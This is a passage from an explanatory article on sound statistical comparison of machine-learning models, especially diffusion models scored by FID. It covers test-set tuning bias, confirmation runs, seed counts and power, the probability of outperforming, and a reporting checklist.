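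Choosing the guidance scale by FID is much safer, because the scale usually affects FID far more than noise does. Dufour and colleagues' search took about 14 FID calculations for each pair of training and sampling seeds. The remaining sampling noise was 0.027 points, so luck can explain only about 0.05 points of the 27-point drop in FID. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) also resampled the real and generated images ten times, and the resulting error bars were small compared with the differences between guidance scales. The baseline's guidance scale should be chosen the same way, as in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), which uses the constant scale with the lowest FID for its baseline.

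In *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026), starting guidance at time 0 instead of 0.1 raised FID from 4.36 to 7.23, which is far too much to be chance. The effect of changing the spacing of the sampling steps is harder to judge, because FID rose only from 4.06 to 4.13, which could well be chance when computed from 10,000 images.

### Does tuning on the test set change the ranking?

Researchers are supposed to choose hyperparameters on a validation set and report the score on a separate test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of using the test set for both. They tested eight classifiers on each of five benchmarks, two with image-like data and three with language tasks. For each of the 40 pairs of classifier and benchmark, they repeated the search 30 times, each time with a new split of the data and 30 random settings, and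 so trained 36,000 models in total. From the 30 models in each search, they picked the one with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

Picking models on the test set raised the average reported accuracy for all 40 pairs, by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. In 35 of the 40 pairs, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated searches. The researchers also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 newly collected images. On these images, the models picked on the test set were no better than those picked on validation data.

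Tuning on the test set affected rankings less when every classifier was tuned that way. When only one was, it overtook a rival that it had trailed under validation tuning in 18 of 40 cases. When all of them were, the average rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. Those pairs differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, well within the noise, and the top model never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing models tuned on the same test set can be reasonable if researchers disclose it. They do not recommend the practice, because the scores are still too high.

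This fits the noise-only calculation, since similar amounts of luck mostly cancel. They did not cancel completely on RTE, where the best classifier gained 1.3 points and the worst gained 2.8. A difference that large could have reversed the order of two models with a true gap of one point. The stable rankings are averages over 30 searches, while most papers run one. Within a single search, tuning everything on the test set reordered an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of classifiers, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the search with validation tuning reordered more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2.

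The study probably understates the problem for small modifications to generative models. It used random search, and a search that learns from earlier test scores could overfit the test set more. Its classifiers also often differed by several points, whereas a modification may change FID by only a few per cent.

### A winning program that had more time

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated a flaw in their own work. They had written Orcetra, a program that automatically chooses a model and its hyperparameters for a table of data. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per data set, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 data sets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established programs. A sign test against FLAML gave *p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

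Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best, while its rivals chose their candidates on training data and used the test set once. It had also checked the time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML. Zhang and Zhao corrected both problems and repeated the comparison on 143 data sets. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance. The tiny *p*-value in the first comparison had not ruled out bias, because a bias that favours one program on every data set also produces consistent wins.

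To separate the two causes, Zhang and Zhao recorded both validation and test scores during the new searches. On 104 data sets, choosing by test score gave Orcetra 37.5% of the wins, and choosing from the same candidates by validation score gave it 32.7%. Selecting by test score therefore added 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining drop of about 20 points to unequal compute, although they did not isolate that effect in the same way.

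The bias in accuracy was also smaller than they had expected. For about 40 candidates, the common approximation *s*√(2 ln *k*) predicted 1.30 percentage points, but they measured 0.27. Part of the gap arises because the formula overstates *c<sub>k</sub>* and because the median number of candidates was 16 rather than about 40. Correcting for both would lower the prediction to about 0.84. Much of the rest probably comes from shared noise, since a test set with unusually easy examples helps every candidate. The bias was exactly zero on two thirds of the classification data sets, because both rules led to the same test score, but it reached 3.25 points on one.

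### Correcting the score without new training runs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to subtract an estimate of the bias, *c<sub>k</sub>s*. This needs no new training, only the number of settings and the noise in each score, but it usually overcorrects because real settings are not equally good and may share noise. The estimate works better as a threshold, since a lead smaller than *c<sub>k</sub>s* could be luck. Expected-best curves contain the same kind of luck because they average the same noisy scores.

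*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate correction for language models whose users search for a good prompt. After the search, the method fixes a shortlist of prompts and splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to calculate the score. It then averages over ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the choice of prompts and the score.

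Zhang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and law questions with eleven models. On average, the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, while the new method stayed within 0.2 points of it. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of reference rather than from selection bias. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with somewhat higher odds for better ones. Under their weights, two prompts scoring 25% and 35% would be picked 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that. When they compared each method with new data for its own rule, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the simple maximum and 0.24 for the new method.

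The correction is more useful for the intervals. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, intervals based on always picking the top scorer contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the weighted choice. But no statistical correction removes the noise in the runs, so a correct interval may still be wide.

### New data and new runs

Scoring the chosen model on new data removes the luck that came from the data used to choose it. For an image generator, the easiest new data to get are newly generated images. In the 2024 guidance study, one evaluation took 30 to 60 minutes on eight processors, so ten evaluations of a chosen model on new images would have added 5 to 10 hours to a search of 30,000 evaluations. Splitting the real images as well is more awkward, because FID depends on the number of images used, and a score computed against half of the real images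 is not comparable with published scores.

Holding out a validation set leaves less data for training a classifier. Orcetra's searches trained on 64% of each data set instead of 80%, and retraining the chosen model on the full 80% raised its share of wins from 32.7% to 40.4%.

Evaluating on new data does not remove training luck, because a network with unusually good weights will score well on any set of images. Fregonara and colleagues did not measure this kind of luck, because both of their selection rules chose from the same trained networks.

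*Confirmation runs* remove both. The researcher picks a setting for each method, trains it again with new seeds and reports only the new scores. If two methods each have six settings with five seeds, the search takes 60 training runs, and five confirmation runs per method add ten more. The difference between the two new means has no selection bias and a standard error of 0.63σ. Reducing that to 0.32σ takes 20 confirmation runs per method, or 40 in total. New runs also give an unreliable setting another chance to fail. The researcher has to report the new scores whatever they show, because trying another setting after a disappointing result makes the confirmation runs part of the search.

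When new runs would take too much compute, the researcher can split the existing seeds. With five seeds, for example, the researcher can choose the setting using three, score it on the other two, and average the scores over all ten possible splits. This requires no extra training, but each choice uses fewer runs and so is more likely to miss the best setting.

Confirmation runs measure the chosen setting accurately, but they can't show whether another search would have found a better one. Finding that out requires repeating the entire search, as Fregonara and colleagues did 30 times for each classifier and benchmark. Their experiments used about 8,000 processor-hours, even though the models were small.

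## Which procedure supports a claim that one variant is better?

Confirmation runs still depend on the luck of a single hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the size of this effect on image classification, image segmentation, two language-classification tasks and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules. The statistics apply to generative models too, but the measured values may not.

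### Repeat the search or repeat the runs

Suppose a search tries *T* settings and a researcher wants an average of *k* scores. A *repeated-search estimator* averages the winners' scores from *k* full searches, each with new random draws, and takes about *k* × *T* training runs. A *single-search estimator* averages the scores from training the winner of one search *k* times, and takes about *k* + *T* runs. For 50 settings and ten scores, that is about 500 runs versus 60. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 scores took 1,070 hours with repeated searches and 21 hours with one.

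The shorter procedure is less accurate because its scores are not independent. Let *V* be the variance of one score when everything varies, including the search, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same search. The average of *k* such scores has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[kV+k(k-1)\rho V\right]=\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

More seeds shrink the first term towards zero, but the second term approaches ρ*V*. If the search picked a slightly worse setting than usual, all *k* scores are slightly worse, and averaging them can't correct that. With ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.19*V* for ten runs and 0.109*V* for 100, and no number of runs brings it below 0.1*V*. Repeating the whole search ten times would bring it to 0.1*V*.

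The correlation also depends on what else the runs share. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were at best about as good as two repeated searches, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. When they varied everything except the search, 100 runs with the same compute were as good as between two and 100 repeated searches, depending on the task. Confirmation runs should therefore use new initial weights, a new image order, new training noise and new sampling noise together.

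Much of the improvement came from changing which examples were used for training and testing, the largest source of variation in the study. Researchers who report FID usually keep the data set fixed, so their results apply to that data set. The search caused about as much variation as the initial weights. Larger searches would probably not have reduced this variation, because the spread between 20 independent searches mostly stopped shrinking before 50 trials.

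### Three rules for declaring a winner

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated pairs of methods, some equally good and some very different, and applied three decision rules. The third uses the *probability of outperforming*, P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B. A researcher estimates it as the share of run pairs that A wins, and resamples the pairs to get a 95% interval. A counts as better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75.

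| Rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, with a minimum gap | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with the same minimum gap | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, from 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

It may seem odd that averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than comparing two single runs. The reason is the minimum gap, which was about twice the standard deviation of a single run. If two methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by *d*, then

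$$P(A>B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 2σ means that A wins 92% of the time, so the averaging rule rejected many methods that the simulation counted as real improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was the main problem, and point out that a t-test adjusts its threshold to the variance and the number of runs. Their result is a good argument against a fixed minimum gap, but not against comparing means with a t-test.

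### What the 0.75 threshold assumes

Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks, so the threshold depends on what researchers happened to publish. They say that each research community should set its own value. They also matched their minimum gap to published improvements, but the two values fit poorly together, because 0.75 corresponds to a gap of only 0.95σ by the formula above.

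Whether a gain meets the 0.75 threshold for the probability of outperforming also depends on its size relative to the noise. With a seed spread of 1.3% of FID, a method needs a 1.2% improvement. With the 0.67% spread that Dufour and colleagues found after tuning guidance, 0.6% is enough. Pairing runs by seed further reduces the improvement needed. In the comparison of optimisers for diffusion models, Muon's lead over AdamW on QM9 was only 0.14%, but sharing seeds made the lead so consistent that the probability of outperforming would be about 0.92.

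*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) adopts the same probability, averaged over tasks, and warns that it cannot distinguish a method that is 1% better on every task from one that is 100% better. The probability can still expose weak claims. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, one algorithm presented as an improvement on another had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating it.

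The second half of the rule is weak because the upper end of an interval is above 0.75 whenever the data fail to rule out 0.75. A small experiment with a wide interval therefore passes it more easily than a large one. *DR3* (2021), a reinforcement-learning paper, applied the rule to simulated kitchen tasks and estimated a probability of 0.8 with an interval from 0.6 to 1.0. It called the improvement significant and meaningful, although the interval reached down to 0.6. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also used the rule. A claim that a method wins at least 75% of the time should require the lower end to be above 0.75.

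*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) recommends a different threshold, 0.70, for calling one algorithm better and treats two algorithms as equivalent below 0.55. The estimate depends on which score is used for each run. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), the estimate was 0.94 with each run's best score during training and 0.86 with each run's final score.

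For a generative model, the difference in mean FID, reported with an interval, is more informative than the probability of outperforming because it gives the size of the gain. The probability is a useful addition for readers who will train only once.

### How many seeds does a comparison need?

The number of seeds should come from the smallest difference worth detecting. Let δ be that difference and σ the seed spread, both as percentages of FID. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ (80% *power*) requires

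$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent seeds per method. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

| True difference in FID | Seeds per method, with a 1.3% spread |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 0.5% | 107 |

A t-test needs about one more seed in each case, because it has to estimate the spread from the same runs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. The probability-of-outperforming rule also needs many runs. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 runs per method give a 95% chance of detecting a true probability of 0.75, and their formula gives 181 runs for a true probability of 0.6.

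With seven seeds per method, a real difference of 1% would reach significance only about 30% of the time. Dufour and colleagues' rule that *N* seeds can resolve a gap of 2σ/√*N* implies that seven are enough, but it accounts for the uncertainty in only one method's mean.

The spread across seeds should also be measured on the recipe being tested. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained one new recipe with two seeds, and the scores on 608 mathematics questions differed by 2.1 to 2.5 points. An earlier recipe varied by only 0.16 points on the same questions. Two seeds give a very rough estimate, but the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the spread, so if the spread were wrong by a factor of 13, the number of seeds would be wrong by a factor of 169.

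More test data cannot replace training runs. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated that 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers at a 2023 conference had more than a 5% chance of ranking their top two methods in the wrong order. That estimate covered only the uncertainty from a limited number of test images. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) added the seed variance of both methods. If the standard deviation across seeds is one percentage point, its formula implies that a one-point lead between two single runs has about a 24% chance of favouring the worse method, even with unlimited test images. That standard deviation comes from small medical data sets, so it may be lower elsewhere.

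### A worked example with 60 runs per method

Suppose a researcher has changed one block of a diffusion model that generates images and can do 60 training runs for each method. The results below are invented.

The researcher first writes down two claims. The main one is that the modification reaches a lower FID than the baseline when both have the same search budget, which calls for the unpaired design. The second is that the modification lowers FID in the baseline's published recipe without retuning, which calls for a paired comparison.

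| Stage | Runs per method | What the researcher trains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 24 | 20 settings shared by both methods, then four more near each method's best, or past the edge of the range if the best lies there |
| Second look | 8 | The four best settings, with two more seeds each |
| Confirmation | 20 | The chosen setting, with 20 new seeds |
| Published recipe | 8 | The baseline's published setting, with eight new seeds |

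The first stage uses one seed per setting because settings usually matter more than seeds at this point. In Omi and colleagues' experiments, this held in 83% of cases even after they removed outlying settings. Among the best settings, the two matter about equally, so the second stage adds seeds. The second stage also gives a rough estimate of the seed spread, which the researcher can use to adjust the number of confirmation runs before starting them. With a spread of 1.3%, 20 runs per method give 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.2%, and eight runs give the same power for a difference of about 2%.

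The researcher fixes the selection rule before the search. The rule excludes any setting with a failed run and selects the one with the lowest mean FID over its three runs, always measured at the last checkpoint. Dufour and colleagues advise tuning with the same kind of FID that the paper will report, because guided and unguided FID favoured different learning rates. The researcher therefore tunes the guidance scale for every trained network, using the golden-section search they recommend, which repeatedly compares two scales inside a range and discards the part beyond the worse one. An error of 0.05 in the scale changed FID about as much as drawing new samples did, so the paper should state the search's tolerance.

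In the confirmation runs, the baseline has a mean FID of 8.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the modification has a mean of 7.86 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The difference is 0.14, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2+0.11^2}{20}}\approx0.033.$$

With 38 degrees of freedom, the 95% t interval for the improvement is 0.14 ± 2.02 × 0.033, or 0.07 to 0.21. The improvement is 1.8% of the baseline's FID, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.6%. A single run of the modification would beat a single run of the baseline about 83% of the time. The t interval is a better choice here than resampling the runs, which works badly in small samples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, resampled intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to their stated 95% coverage.

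At the published setting, the means over eight runs are 8.10 and 8.07, with the same standard deviations. The interval for the improvement runs from −1.0% to 1.8%, so the researcher can't conclude that the modification helps there or that it doesn't. The same reinforcement-learning paper describes a comparison in which 5 to 15 runs gave no significant difference, but more runs showed a real one. The first stage adds little evidence in this example. The modification had the lower FID at 13 of the 20 shared settings, and 20 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 26% of the time.

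The data therefore allow this conclusion: "After a search of 32 runs per method, the modification lowered FID on this data set by 1.8% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.6%, 20 new runs per method). At the baseline's published setting, the effect was unclear (−1.0% to 1.8%, eight runs per method)." They don't show that the modification improves diffusion models in general, or that people can add it without retuning.

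The interval also leaves out variation between repeated searches. If each method's true mean FID varied from search to search with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the interval would widen to about 0.1% to 3.4%. The researcher could have measured this variation by dividing the 60 runs into five separate searches of 12 runs each, but the result would have described what a 12-run search usually finds rather than what a 60-run search finds.

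### When only one large run is affordable

With one training run per method and a seed spread of 1.3%, an FID gap below about 3.6% could easily be chance. Large effects are still clear. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) compared image representations for a diffusion model. It chose the learning rate and two noise settings on a smaller model, then kept them fixed for one large run per representation. The best FID was 78.5 with raw pixels, 30.8 with one compressed representation and 21.2 with another. Seed noise could not plausibly explain gaps that large, although a separate hyperparameter search for each representation at full size might have changed them somewhat.

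For smaller effects, most of the evidence has to come from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run of a language model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million, if the training data grow in proportion to the model. But small models need more tuning. The share of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 or 16 settings per size, the results were too noisy to show how loss falls as models grow. The trend was visible with 64 settings, but the estimate of it was accurate only with 256.

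They tested the approach on the old question of whether a transformer should normalise its numbers before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm gave lower losses as models grew within the range they tested, and it was easier to tune. They had tried about four times as many settings for post-norm at the two smaller sizes, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain its higher losses. Extrapolating to much larger models was less reliable. In the extrapolation, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each method had its own lower limit on loss, but not if they shared one.

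The size of an advantage can also change with scale. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimiser carefully and found that the fastest ones trained a language model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have picked the right optimisers but greatly overestimated their benefit at the larger scale.

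There is less evidence for diffusion models, but it is encouraging. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They found that the same learning rate suited the three smallest models, then used it for the rest. FID fell predictably with compute, but they left the smallest model out of the fit because it was a clear outlier. They also had to tune guidance separately for every model and metric. The best guidance scale fell as models grew, so using one scale at every size would have distorted the comparison. The study covers one family of models and doesn't test whether a modification that is better at a small size is also better at a large one.

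A shared setting can also be misleading at small scale. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on two versions of a data set, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better. They recommend ranking data sets with a very low learning rate. Across 23 data sets, this gave a rank correlation above 0.95 with the results of a larger, fully tuned model. The method would be risky for changes to the model or its initial weights, because a very low learning rate gave LoRA-GA its false 11-point lead in the LoRA comparisons.

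A researcher with one large run should therefore tune both methods at two or three smaller sizes, repeat the chosen settings with several seeds, and check whether the difference shrinks as the models grow. The large run can show that training doesn't break down at full size. A run at 3 billion parameters showed this for HybridNorm. If the advantage holds at every small size, the researcher can claim an improvement over that range and describe the large run as consistent with it. Claiming a percentage gain at full size would require more large runs.

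### What a reader needs to check a comparison

Small differences in how scores are selected can affect a comparison more than the modification being tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that the published scores for an algorithm called CURL were the highest of ten evaluations during training. Its baseline scored far higher than CURL when scored the same way. Another algorithm, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. The paper imitated this for the baseline with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on training, and the baseline's scores rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's lead.

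Fixing the rules in advance makes such choices visible. Before each run, *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* recorded its acceptance criteria, the final measurements it would take and its stopping rules, and its analysis included models that failed a criterion. A reader of a comparison between generative models needs the following:

| Item | What the reader can check |
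|---|---|
| The main claim and score, and when the researchers fixed them | Whether they chose the question after seeing the results |
| The ranges, number of settings and compute for each method, including runs during development | Whether both methods had a similar chance to do well |
| The rule for choosing the setting, checkpoint and guidance scale | Where the researchers took a best score |
| The number of new runs at the chosen setting | Whether the reported score has selection bias |
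| The random draws that differed between runs | Which kinds of luck the interval covers |
| The score of every run, including failures | Whether another summary would change the result |
| The difference between the methods, with its interval | How large the gain is, and how certain |
| The real images, number of generated images and code used for FID | Whether the scores are comparable |
| The baseline's score at its published setting, in the same code | Whether the baseline works as well as it should |
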